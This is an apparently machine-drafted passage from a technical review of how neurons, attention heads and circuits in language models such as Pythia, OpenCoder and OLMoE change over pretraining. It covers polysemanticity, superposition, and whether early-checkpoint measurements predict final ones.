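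After step 3,000, the head's attention rose only from 85% to 93%, but its direct effect became almost five times as large. A pattern score would therefore leave out much of its later development. In Pythia 410M, the corresponding head's attention rose from 6% to 72% and then fell to 34% by the end of training. During that fall, its direct effect grew from −0.25 to −2.10.

Before this role developed, the model did worse than chance. At step 2,000 it ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 32% of cases, because other heads were already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the model's output shifted towards the right name. The model's loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so it did not reveal the problem. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine further 160M runs, to 28%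 on average.

Copying the late head's final weights into the model at step 2,000, with everything else unchanged, raised accuracy from 32% to 69%. The early model must therefore already have contained much of the information the head needs. But the transplant closed only 35% of the gap between the early and finished models in the average difference between the two names' scores, so other parts of the network had to develop too. In the finished model, replacing this head's output with an average still left accuracy at 78%.

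Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. One explanation they suggest is that lowering the repeated name's score becomes useful only once other heads have raised it.

Accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in Pythia 160M and 410M and at step 1,000 in Pythia 1B, and it recovered soon afterwards in all three models. These low points are close together in total tokens, at 2.1 to 4.2 billion, but correspond to 26, 10 and 2 tokens per parameter respectively. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 1B model would therefore be well past the dip, while the 160M model would still be in or near it.

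## Whether neurons become more or less polysemantic during training

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input such as "written in German" or "inside a for loop". One hypothesis is that polysemanticity rises and then falls: a model first packs new features into whatever neurons it has, and longer training then separates them. To test this directly, researchers would have to count the features that each neuron responds to at successive checkpoints. As a rough version of that count, suppose a model has learned K features and each of them activates s of its m neurons. Then

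average features per neuron = K × s / m

Since the number of neurons is fixed, polysemanticity rises when the model learns more features and falls when each feature occupies fewer neurons. For the hypothesis to hold, the first effect would have to be larger early in training and the second larger later. Most of the evidence from language models covers only one of the two effects.

### Too few neurons for the features

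The usual explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then try to restore the list:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A network with two dimensions for five features stored more of them when they were present less often. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

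The simplest case has two features and a single hidden number, h. Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that one feature increases h and the other decreases it.

| Features present | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are present. If each is independently present with probability p, the average squared error is 2p². Reserving h for the first feature and always guessing the average value of the second gives an error of p(1 − p). Sharing h between the features is therefore better when p is below one third, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 50 times smaller. The ReLU at the output is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a purely linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves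 at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

A ReLU neuron in an MLP layer can't use this trick alone, because it has no negative outputs, but several neurons can share features. Suppose four neurons store six features, one for each possible pair of neurons, and each feature switches on both neurons in its pair. A later layer can detect a feature by checking that both of its neurons are on. Every neuron then responds to three unrelated features. This works when only one feature is present at a time. If two features with no neuron in common occur together, all four neurons are on and all six features seem to be present.

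Under this account, polysemanticity should rise with the number of training tokens for as long as the model keeps learning features, and superposition by itself gives no reason for it to fall later. The rate of increase depends on how rare the remaining features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.1, and a model learns a feature after it has appeared a fixed number of times in the training data, then ten times as many tokens would give about eight times as many features. If the model stored them all in the same way, the average neuron would respond to about eight times as many features.

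### Accidents of initialisation

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are plenty of them. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their toy model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, with at least as many hidden neurons as features and a penalty on large activations. If W_i lists feature i's weights on the neurons, and constant factors are left out, it changes at the rate

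(1 − ‖W_i‖²) W_i − (sum over other features j of ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j) − λ sign(W_i)

The first term strengthens the feature in proportion to its existing weights. The second pushes it away from features with overlapping weights. The third, the penalty, shrinks every weight by the same amount regardless of its size. A weight therefore grows only if it exceeds λ / (1 − ‖W_i‖²), and that threshold rises as the feature becomes well represented. Small weights shrink to zero one after another until, after a time of about 1/λ, each feature has a single neuron left, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

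In a layer of m neurons, two features have a 1-in-m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, interference between the features drives one of them off the neuron during training. If the signs are opposite, W_i · W_j is negative, the interference term is zero, and the neuron keeps both features. With n features, this gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features agreed with the formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096.

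In this theory, s falls from m to 1 early in training and then stays there, so polysemanticity falls and levels off. More tokens would not remove the remaining collisions, because these do not increase the loss when no two features ever occur together, as in the theory's training data. If two colliding features did occur together, their opposite signs would cancel, and training would tend to separate them, though often only weakly. Two independent features that each occur on one token in 10,000 coincide on one in 100 million, or about 3,000 times in a run as long as Pythia's. Incidental polysemanticity might therefore decline slowly over a very long run. The theory also relies on an activation penalty that language models normally lack, and on hidden values that can be negative.

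An untrained neuron has random weights and responds a little to almost everything. Under both accounts, polysemanticity should therefore fall at first, as features settle on particular neurons. Superposition may then increase it, but neither account predicts a rise followed by a fall.

### Rare features and late monosemantic neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, counted monosemantic neurons throughout training, which was possible because they had created the features themselves. Their main task was to recover 512 features from a random projection of them into 64 dimensions. The network had one hidden layer, often with 1,024 ReLU neurons. They scored each neuron by presenting the features one at a time at full strength:

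r = (response to the feature that activates the neuron most) / (sum of its positive responses to all features)

A neuron with responses of 2, 1 and 1 to three features and none to the rest has an r of 0.5. A neuron counted as monosemantic if its r was above 0.999.

When all features were equally common, models trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so good performance on this task doesn't depend on how polysemantic the neurons are. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five more had two. The models with low learning rates relied on neurons that responded to a large share of the features.

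In another set of runs, feature frequencies followed the 1/i^1.1 pattern, which makes the most common feature about 950 times as frequent as the rarest. The number of monosemantic neurons in these runs kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues explain that rare features take a long time to learn and barely affect the average loss, and that the model gains a monosemantic neuron each time it learns one. In the equal-frequency runs, they saw too little change after the plateau to suggest that training could turn a polysemantic solution into a monosemantic one at constant loss. So the late increase probably came from the model learning new features rather than from existing polysemantic neurons becoming monosemantic.

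This result may not carry over to language models, because the networks studied had twice as many neurons as features. A rare feature learned late could take a mostly unused neuron. In a network with more features than neurons, it would have to share neurons already in use. As this reasoning predicts, Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons made the network more monosemantic. Even their most monosemantic models had roughly 64 highly polysemantic neurons, about one for each input dimension.

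### Monosemantic neurons in larger models

A rival claim is that better models have fewer monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that losing such neurons is a key reason why performance improves with scale. As evidence, they report that switching off a neuron for French text in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters raised the loss on French less in the larger models.

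This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of training time, because the finished Pythia models differ in both size and tokens per parameter. A larger model may also have several French neurons, each of which matters less but is still monosemantic.

Wang and colleagues also measure monosemanticity in a way that mainly reflects rare firing. Their score for a neuron on a given input is

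(activation − average activation)² / variance of the activation

A neuron that outputs 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 otherwise scores (1 − p)/p when it fires. The score is 1 if the neuron fires on half of all tokens and 9,999 if it fires on one token in 10,000. A neuron that responds to ten unrelated words, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, therefore gets the same score, 9,999, as a neuron that responds to a single word ten times as common. By this measure, a ReLU model would tend to look more monosemantic with training simply because its activation ratio falls.

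A training method that suppresses high-scoring activations reportedly worked well on language, image and physics tasks. This suggests that discouraging rare, strong activations can help a model, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training discourages them as the number of training tokens grows.

### German-text neurons in Pythia 70M

Single neurons in a language model can gain and lose a role within a few thousand training steps. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, looked for neurons in Pythia 70M whose activation alone distinguishes German from English in European Parliament text. Of the model's roughly 12,000 neurons, 229 had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) above 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most did so only briefly, with scores that peaked around checkpoint 10 and had dropped steeply by checkpoint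 15. If the untrained model is checkpoint 0, these are steps 512 and 5,000, or about 15 and 150 tokens per parameter. A 70M model examined near its compute-optimal budget could therefore contain many German detectors that disappear soon afterwards.

It's unclear how this affected polysemanticity. The test compares only two languages, so a neuron that also responds to Swedish or mathematical notation could pass it. A neuron that stops detecting German may have switched to another single feature, taken on several, or stopped doing anything useful. Most of the 229 neurons had no noticeable effect on the loss when Quirke and colleagues replaced their activations with their averages on English text.

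One neuron in layer 3 kept its role. Its F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. The model's reliance on it grew for much longer. Removing the neuron raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100.

Part of this growing effect came from neurons in later layers that help the model continue common German three-token sequences. The model could already predict these sequences around checkpoint 10 without the German neuron, but the sequence neurons later came to depend on it. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this reduces interference from superposition, since a detector for a German sequence might otherwise respond weakly to unrelated text. If they are right, longer training made these neurons more selective without giving them a new function. But Quirke and colleagues chose the sequences because they depended on the German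 neuron, so the results don't show how common this change is.

### Features across checkpoints

Other researchers track features instead of neurons. They use sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is a candidate feature.

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained a series of autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia 410M and other models, one for each checkpoint, with each starting from the previous one's weights. Features for a single token, such as "century", existed even in the untrained model, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually during training. Some features kept their meaning throughout, some shifted to another token or to a concept, and some developed from noise into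 a coherent group. The features' directions kept changing after their meanings had settled, and stabilised only late in training.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders, which learn a single set of features shared across several checkpoints. Between 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens, low-level or uninterpretable features in Pythia faded while detectors for grammatical categories strengthened. Features continued to shift from representing single tokens to representing abstract groups after accuracy had levelled off.

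These studies show which features a model has, but not how they are distributed over neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features. In one model the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. In another they are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. An ideal autoencoder would find the same two features in either model. Shi and colleagues note that the second arrangement doesn't involve superposition either, since the directions are still perpendicular. Xu and colleagues studied the residual stream, where no activation function makes individual coordinates special, so their features give even less information about MLP neurons.

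The features an autoencoder finds may also differ from those the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. *Sparse Transformer* allows a direct check, because only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer of its main model are active on any token, and their output vectors are the directions an autoencoder should find. The closest autoencoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to these vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The same study trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so the dense neurons were highly polysemantic even though they imitated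 the same computation.

When a neuron shifts from responding to tokens to responding to concepts, its meanings also become harder to count. A neuron that first responds to "arrival" and later to all nouns made from verbs responds to far more words, but it arguably still has one feature. A measure based on the variety of words would still show an increase in polysemanticity.

Word forms can also distort a count in the other direction. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared neuron activations for the same word in different senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money, with activations for different words of similar meaning. In all nine finished models tested, activations overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was. Among inputs containing words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron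 in GPT-2 shared a word form. A neuron that only detects the string "bank" can therefore look polysemantic. If such detectors become less common as concepts develop, measured polysemanticity would fall for that reason alone. Autoencoders don't remove the problem, since 18% to 36% of the features active on words with several senses failed to distinguish the senses.

### The for loop in OpenCoder

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how strongly each of the 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, responds to Python's `for` loop. The paper reports a value called sparsity at four points in training, which at first sight seems to rise and then fall.

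| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Sparsity for the `for` loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.390 |
| 4.19 billion | 2.8 | 0.471 |
| 83.9 billion | 56 | 0.538 |
| 2,034 billion | 1,360 | 0.505 |

Wilam measures each neuron's response as its average activation at the word "for" when it opens a loop, minus its average at the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. Both averages are in units of the neuron's ordinary variation. Sparsity is the share of the total squared response that comes from the 5% of neurons with the largest values, so it would be 0.05 if all neurons responded equally.

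This number measures how concentrated one construct is, which is closer to s than to the number of features per neuron. It is unrelated to a layer's activation sparsity. If the `for` loop and the `import` statement were both represented by a single neuron, each construct would be perfectly concentrated even though the neuron was polysemantic. If a hundred thousand neurons responded equally to `for` and to nothing else, they would all be monosemantic, but the loop would have low concentration.

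The `for` loop isn't typical either. It was one of two constructs, out of the 169 that Wilam followed, with sparsity below 0.5 at the first trained checkpoint. Its measurement also includes some of the response to code that tends to appear near loops, because the comparison prompts did not perfectly match the loop prompts in this respect.

A companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), comes closer to measuring polysemanticity. It takes the top 5% of neurons for each of the 169 constructs and measures how much these sets overlap. Between 4.19 billion and 2,034 billion training tokens, the overlap fell by more than the measurement noise for 11,402 of the 14,196 pairs of constructs and rose for 1,868. The share of neurons in none of the sets fell from 23% to 11%.

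Because every set has the same size, the average number of sets per neuron is always 169 × 0.05, or 8.45. Among neurons in at least one set, however, the average falls from 11.0 to 9.5, so the model spread these constructs over more neurons. This is modest evidence that polysemanticity declines over a long run, although the fixed 5% cut-off makes it impossible to tell whether the number of neurons each construct needed rose or fell. Each neuron could also have taken on features that the test didn't include, since OpenCoder trained on 607 programming languages and the prompts were all in Python. The distribution also stayed very uneven, with three neurons in all 169 sets at the end.

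Individual neurons kept changing roles throughout training. Only 14% of the neurons in a construct's set at 84 billion tokens were still in it at the end. Almost all the neurons that dropped well out of one set were in another construct's set afterwards (97%, compared with 88% expected by chance). A neuron can therefore belong to many constructs' sets over training without belonging to more of them at any one time.

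The sets also came to depend less on the specific token and more on its role in the code. OpenCoder has different tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line. At the first trained checkpoint, the overlap between the loop's neuron sets for these two tokens was 44% of the maximum that the noise allowed, and by the end of training it was 59%. The overlap rose for all twelve constructs that have two such tokens. This result, measured directly on neurons, agrees with the autoencoder studies.

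### Rarely firing neurons

A neuron that fires on very few tokens is plausibly monosemantic, like the OPT neurons that respond to variants of a single word. Neurons do tend to have clearer meanings when training forces them to fire rarely. In *Sparse Transformer*, a language model described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which other texts would also activate it strongly. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the model with 8 active neurons per layer and 67% accurate for a dense model of the same width, compared with 50% by chance. But the sparse model activates only 0.1% of its neurons on each token. Ordinary ReLU models remain far less sparse even as their activation ratio slowly falls, so that fall may not have the same effect.

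A neuron can also fire rarely because training has hardly changed it. If an untrained ReLU neuron's input is normally distributed across tokens, with a mean 4.3 standard deviations below zero, the neuron will fire on about one token in 100,000. Those tokens may well be occurrences of one word, because the same word tends to produce similar vectors, so the neuron's strongest activations would make it look like a word detector. The score of Jermyn and colleagues has the same weakness. If a random neuron's bias is so negative that only one feature can activate it, its r is 1 before any training.

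The token budget affects how likely this confusion is. A neuron that fires on one token in 10 million would fire about 140 times in a run of 1.4 billion tokens, the compute-optimal budget for a 70M-parameter model, and about 30,000 times in a run as long as Pythia's. Since a ReLU neuron learns only from the tokens on which it fires, a rarely firing neuron in a briefly trained model is more likely to have weights close to their random starting values. Comparing its weights with those in the checkpoint from before training would show whether they are.

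Researchers could also find out whether the model uses the neuron by removing it and measuring the loss only on the tokens where it fires.

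## Whether an early measurement predicts the final one

An early measurement can correctly predict how many neurons or heads will do something without predicting which ones. Suppose 100 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead at an early checkpoint and 100 are dead at the end. The early count matches the final count exactly, even if the two groups share only the ten neurons expected by chance. The count is enough to estimate how much computation a sparse model saves, but a researcher labelling individual neurons needs the groups to match.

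### Activation ratios at 20 tokens per parameter

The curves fitted by Luo and colleagues give an activation ratio for any token budget, so we can compare the ratio at the compute-optimal budget with its limit. The table makes this comparison at 20 tokens per parameter, excluding embedding parameters as they did. The last column shows the relative change remaining after that point.

| Model | Tokens | Activation ratio | Limit | Remaining change |
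|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU 0.1B | 2 billion | 9.3% | 6.1% | −34% |
| ReLU 0.2B | 4 billion | 9.5% | 6.7% | −29% |
| ReLU 0.4B | 8 billion | 9.2% | 6.9% | −25% |
| ReLU 0.8B | 16 billion | 9.9% | 7.2% | −27% |
| ReLU 1.2B | 24 billion | 9.7% | 7.8% | −20% |
| ReLU 2.4B | 48 billion | 9.4% | 6.5% | −31% |
| SiLU 0.1B | 2 billion | 33.6% | 40.9% | +22% |
| SiLU 0.2B | 4 billion | 32.5% | 39.0% | +20% |
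| SiLU 0.4B | 8 billion | 33.6% | 38.5% | +15% |
| SiLU 0.8B | 16 billion | 34.7% | 38.3% | +10% |
| SiLU 1.2B | 24 billion | 35.7% | 38.2% | +7% |

A measurement at the compute-optimal point, 20 tokens per parameter, gives the right order of magnitude for the final ratio and makes it easy to distinguish a ReLU model from a SiLU one. It is less useful for comparing models with the same activation function. For example, the 1.2B model has the highest ratio of the SiLU models at that point but the lowest limit.

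Correcting the 2.4B model's early reading for the remaining change predicts its limit only slightly better than ignoring that reading. In the five smaller ReLU models, the limit is on average 73% of the early reading. Applying that factor to the 2.4B model's early reading of 9.4% gives a forecast of 6.9%, compared with its fitted limit of 6.5%. Using the average limit of the five smaller models as the forecast instead gives 7.0%.

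Taking more readings before the compute-optimal point would not help much with the larger ReLU models. By 24 billion tokens, the 1.2B curve has completed only about 6% of its fall, counting from where the formula starts. A curve with a limit of 4% instead of 7.8% (b = −2.836 and c = 0.000315 in the formula) would stay within 0.01 percentage points of the fitted one up to 24 billion tokens. At 300 billion tokens, or 250 per parameter, it would be at 7.2% and the fitted curve at 8.2%. Early readings fluctuate by far more than 0.01 points, so it's impossible to tell from them which limit is correct.

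SiLU curves are easier to extrapolate because they change fastest at the start. When the exponent α is close to 1, as it is for the three largest SiLU models, the distance to the limit halves each time the token budget doubles. The 1.2B curve gives 33.3% at 12 billion tokens and 35.7% at 24 billion. Adding the 2.4-point difference to the later value gives 38.1%, almost exactly the fitted limit. For the 0.1B model, where α is about 0.5, the same method gives 36.5%, while the fitted limit is 40.9%. An error of one point in the later reading also shifts the forecast by two points.

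All of this relies on fitted curves. A researcher with only an early checkpoint might measure something slightly different, because Luo and colleagues set the permitted error using the last five checkpoints of each run, which don't exist yet at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why sparsity can seem to settle early

Cetin and colleagues found that sparsity settled after about 1 billion tokens in ReLU models trained with an L1 penalty. Their 1.5-billion-parameter run ended at about 21 tokens per parameter, so it may have been too short to show a decline lasting hundreds of billions of tokens. The 1.2B ReLU curve of Luo and colleagues falls only from 9.9% to 9.7% between 1 and 24 billion tokens, so it would also have looked settled if the run had stopped there.

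Cetin and colleagues also counted nonzero activations instead of using CETT-PPL-1%. The penalty sharply reduces that count at the start of training, which would make a slow decline among the remaining neurons hard to see.

Sparsity doesn't always settle early, even with a penalty. When Cetin and colleagues introduced a stronger penalty later in training, the number of nonzero activations rose considerably as training went on, so an early count would have underestimated the final one.

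### Neuron rankings in mixture-of-experts models

For individual neurons, the best evidence over a long run comes from mixture-of-experts models. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in the experts of OLMoE and OpenMoE at successive checkpoints:

importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × ‖w_out‖

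The routing weight is the share of the layer's output that the model assigns to the neuron's expert on a given token. It is zero for tokens that don't pass through that expert. A neuron therefore scores highly if it adds a lot to the residual stream across the whole text. The researchers used the same texts at every checkpoint and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did the same for whole experts by adding up the scores of each expert's neurons.

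| Comparison | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| First and last checkpoint | 20 and 5,033 billion tokens | 200 and 1,100 billion tokens |
| Neurons, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Neurons, first and last | 0.337 | 0.450 |
| Experts, neighbouring checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Experts, first and last | 0.433 | 0.526 |

OLMoE's first checkpoint comes after about 20 training tokens per active parameter, or 3 per parameter overall. A ranking of neurons by importance at that point is a poor predictor of which will matter most after 5 trillion tokens. The ranking can change substantially even if neighbouring checkpoints agree closely, because small changes add up over 33 intervals.

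The changes accumulate more slowly than they would if every interval reshuffled the ranking independently. In that case, the correlations would roughly multiply, and 33 intervals at 0.939 would leave a correlation of only about 0.13. The actual correlation is 0.337, which suggests that some neurons keep their importance or regain it later.

Changes in routing could have caused much of this, since a neuron's score falls when its expert receives fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested this by selecting cases where at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the correlation between neuron rankings was below 0.90. On new texts, 209 of 240 such cases in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE still met both conditions. Neurons therefore gain and lose importance within experts even when the routing hardly changes.

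The degree of specialisation, by contrast, was already near its final level at the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens. For each subject area, such as code or medicine, the researchers took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. At that checkpoint, OLMoE's sets for two samples from the same area overlapped by 70.5%, compared with 20.8% for samples from different areas. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pretraining. An early measurement would have predicted how strongly neurons specialise by subject, but not which neurons specialise in which subject.

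These scores identify neurons that matter to a finished model's performance. In six finished models, removing the 10% of neurons with the highest scores on code cut accuracy on two programming tests to 0.4% or less. Removing a random 10% never lowered performance on any task by more than 16 points. But Zhou and colleagues didn't choose neurons at an early checkpoint and then remove them from a later model, which would directly test whether early scores still identify the neurons that matter.

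### An early map tested on a later model

Wilam ran that test on OpenCoder-1.5B, a dense model, by removing the 7,373 neurons that respond most to each Python construct. For 16 constructs, the grammar largely determines certain later tokens, such as the colon after "for x in y". If the model relies on a construct's neurons to predict those tokens, removing the neurons should raise the loss there. The table shows how much more the loss rose at those tokens than when Wilam removed random sets of the same size.

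| Neurons removed | Model tested at | Extra rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Set from 4 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 0.06 |
| Set from 84 billion tokens | 84 billion tokens | 0.25 |
| Set from 2,034 billion tokens | 2,034 billion tokens | 0.40 |
| Set from 84 billion tokens | 2,034 billion tokens | 0.14 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By 84 billion tokens, the model had trained on 56 tokens per parameter, and its loss at most of these positions had stopped falling. The old map therefore lost most of its predictive value even though the model's behaviour barely changed.

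The set of neurons assigned to a construct was also still changing near the end of training, so an early measurement had no final set to predict. About 46% of a construct's neurons left its set over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Measurement noise accounts for 16 percentage points of that, because two versions of the same test disagree by 16 points at a single checkpoint. Stopping the run 100 billion tokens earlier would have given a noticeably different map of neurons to constructs.

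However, 57% of the neurons that left a construct's set between neighbouring checkpoints returned at some later checkpoint, compared with 17% of comparable neurons outside the set. Wilam concludes that each construct has a lasting pool of neurons that can represent it, and that the model uses a changing selection from that pool. This would also explain why OLMoE's rankings stay more similar than they would under independent reshuffling. If Wilam is right, combining sets from several checkpoints might predict later sets better than using a set from a single checkpoint.

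In dense models, the neurons most important for recalling facts also change during training. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) scored neurons by how much they raise the probability of the right answer. According to Wilam's summary, the top 1% of neurons in OLMo-7B overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. But the study also reports that importance in a mixture-of-experts model became stable within 100,000 steps, which seems to conflict with the results for OLMoE and OpenMoE. Those results used a different score, based on the size of a neuron's contribution to any text rather than its effect on recalling facts. Both findings could be true if a model kept using the same neurons for a few hundred facts while the ranking of most other neurons changed.

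Some neurons do keep their roles. Wilam cites work by Nandan and colleagues (2025) on universal neurons, which have close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds. In GPT-2 Small, over 80% of these neurons persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000. In the second MLP layer of the Pythia models, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) followed neurons whose inputs to the activation function have an unusual distribution. These neurons stood out from the rest after about 50 billion tokens and changed relatively little afterwards. Fifty billion tokens is about 700 per parameter for the 70M model but only about 4 for the 12B model.

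The persistent neurons in these studies belong to small groups picked out by an unusual property, whereas Wilam's sets cover 5% of the model. When Wilam tightened the cut-off to the top 1%, the sets changed at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the changes aren't only due to neurons close to the cut-off. But each of these smaller sets still had about 1,500 neurons, so a core of a few dozen could have stayed the same without affecting the result much.

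Silent neurons are probably more predictable than working ones, since Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were silent at step 50,000 and switched them off for the rest of the run without losing accuracy.

### Heads that change while the method stays

A model can keep using the same method for a task even when the attention heads that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. A circuit is a small set of heads and MLP layers that is enough to do a task. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

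One of their tasks was the one Dahiya and Blondin used, in which a sentence names John and Mary, repeats "John", and should continue with "Mary". In the finished Pythia 160M, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

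Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. Head 6 of layer 4 in Pythia 160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (roughly 25 per parameter) and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion (roughly 185 per parameter). A map of the circuit made near the compute-optimal budget could therefore include a head that later drops out. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing ordered sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost that role to another head.

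To see whether the method changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each model's performance on the "John and Mary" task depended on each step. They measured this at many checkpoints in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, beginning once all the types of heads had appeared. Each step's share stayed fairly stable and was generally above 50%, and the share for the heads in the last step was above 70%. None of the models showed a sudden shift when individual heads changed roles.

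This supports using an early circuit to describe the method, at least for simple tasks. Shares between 50% and 70% leave room for other mechanisms, which could change without affecting the measurements much. The paper also warns that harder tasks may allow more methods, so there could be more switching between them. Mapping the circuit too early can also miss part of the method. A map of Pythia 160M made before step 2,000, for example, would have missed the role of the head that took it on only after that step.

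Neurons and heads in the same circuit can also differ in how long they keep their roles. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M match verbs to their subjects. According to Wilam's summary, accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the heads involved kept changing in every run. The number of neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, and most of those remaining then kept their role. In a few unusual runs, the set of neurons changed abruptly instead. An early list of neurons would therefore have included many that later dropped out, and a single run would not have shown whether its pattern was typical.

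### Whether small models settle sooner

Luo and colleagues report that activation ratios converge faster in smaller models. In *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the activations of layers in the Pythia models stabilised more slowly in the smaller models. These results can both be true, because the activation ratio measures how many neurons are active, not which ones. A layer could keep 8% of its neurons active per token while the neurons that fire on a given token keep changing.

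Other studies find small models less stable in this second sense. Tigges and colleagues saw more abrupt changes in the circuits of Pythia 70M and 160M than in those of larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. Predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in all but the smaller models, and did so faster in larger ones.

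Limited capacity might explain this, since a small model may have to keep reusing its neurons and heads. The learning rate might also explain it, because Pythia's smaller models had higher peak rates (0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00012 for the 12B model), so their weights moved further at each step. Too little training can't explain it in Pythia, where the smallest models have by far the most tokens per parameter.

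Even totals such as the activation ratio don't clearly converge sooner in small models, since the 0.1B ReLU model of Luo and colleagues is the slowest to converge relative to its size. A small model trained far past the compute-optimal ratio may therefore predict a larger model's final activation ratio well, but not how long the larger model's neurons keep their roles.

### Checkpoints and finished short runs

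A researcher who wants to examine a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 24 billion tokens can train one for exactly that many tokens or take a checkpoint from a longer run. If the longer run lasts 1.2 trillion tokens and the learning rate follows a cosine curve, the learning rate at that checkpoint is still within 1% of its peak. By the end of a 24-billion-token run, it has typically fallen to a tenth of its peak or less.

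When the learning rate falls tenfold, the weight updates become about ten times smaller, and neurons may keep their roles because their weights hardly move. A finished short run could therefore look more settled than a checkpoint from a longer run at the same number of tokens, even though its neurons and heads might have changed roles if training had continued at the higher rate.

OpenCoder's main training run kept a constant learning rate, and its neuron sets never settled. In a branch that split off at 1.57 trillion tokens, the learning rate was lowered over the next 100 billion tokens, and the sets then changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. The training data changed at the same time, so Wilam could not tell whether the slowdown came from the lower learning rate or the change in data.

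The length of a training run also seems to affect when a model appears to settle. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared models' internal vectors for words at each checkpoint with those at the end. The similarity levelled off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo 3, which is about a third of the run in each case. If the vectors needed only a fixed amount of text to settle, OLMo 3 should have levelled off much sooner.

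Part of this pattern may come from the method, because similarity to the final checkpoint is always highest at the end of training, even in a model that never stops changing. Comparing checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart, as Wilam did, avoids this problem.

An early measurement might predict the end of pretraining well but the released model less well. In Instella, another mixture-of-experts model, instruction tuning changed the ranking of neurons more than either of the two preceding stages did. The correlation between rankings before and after instruction tuning was 0.849, compared with 0.970 for the same step in OLMoE. Comparisons between models from different developers also reflect differences in data and optimiser.

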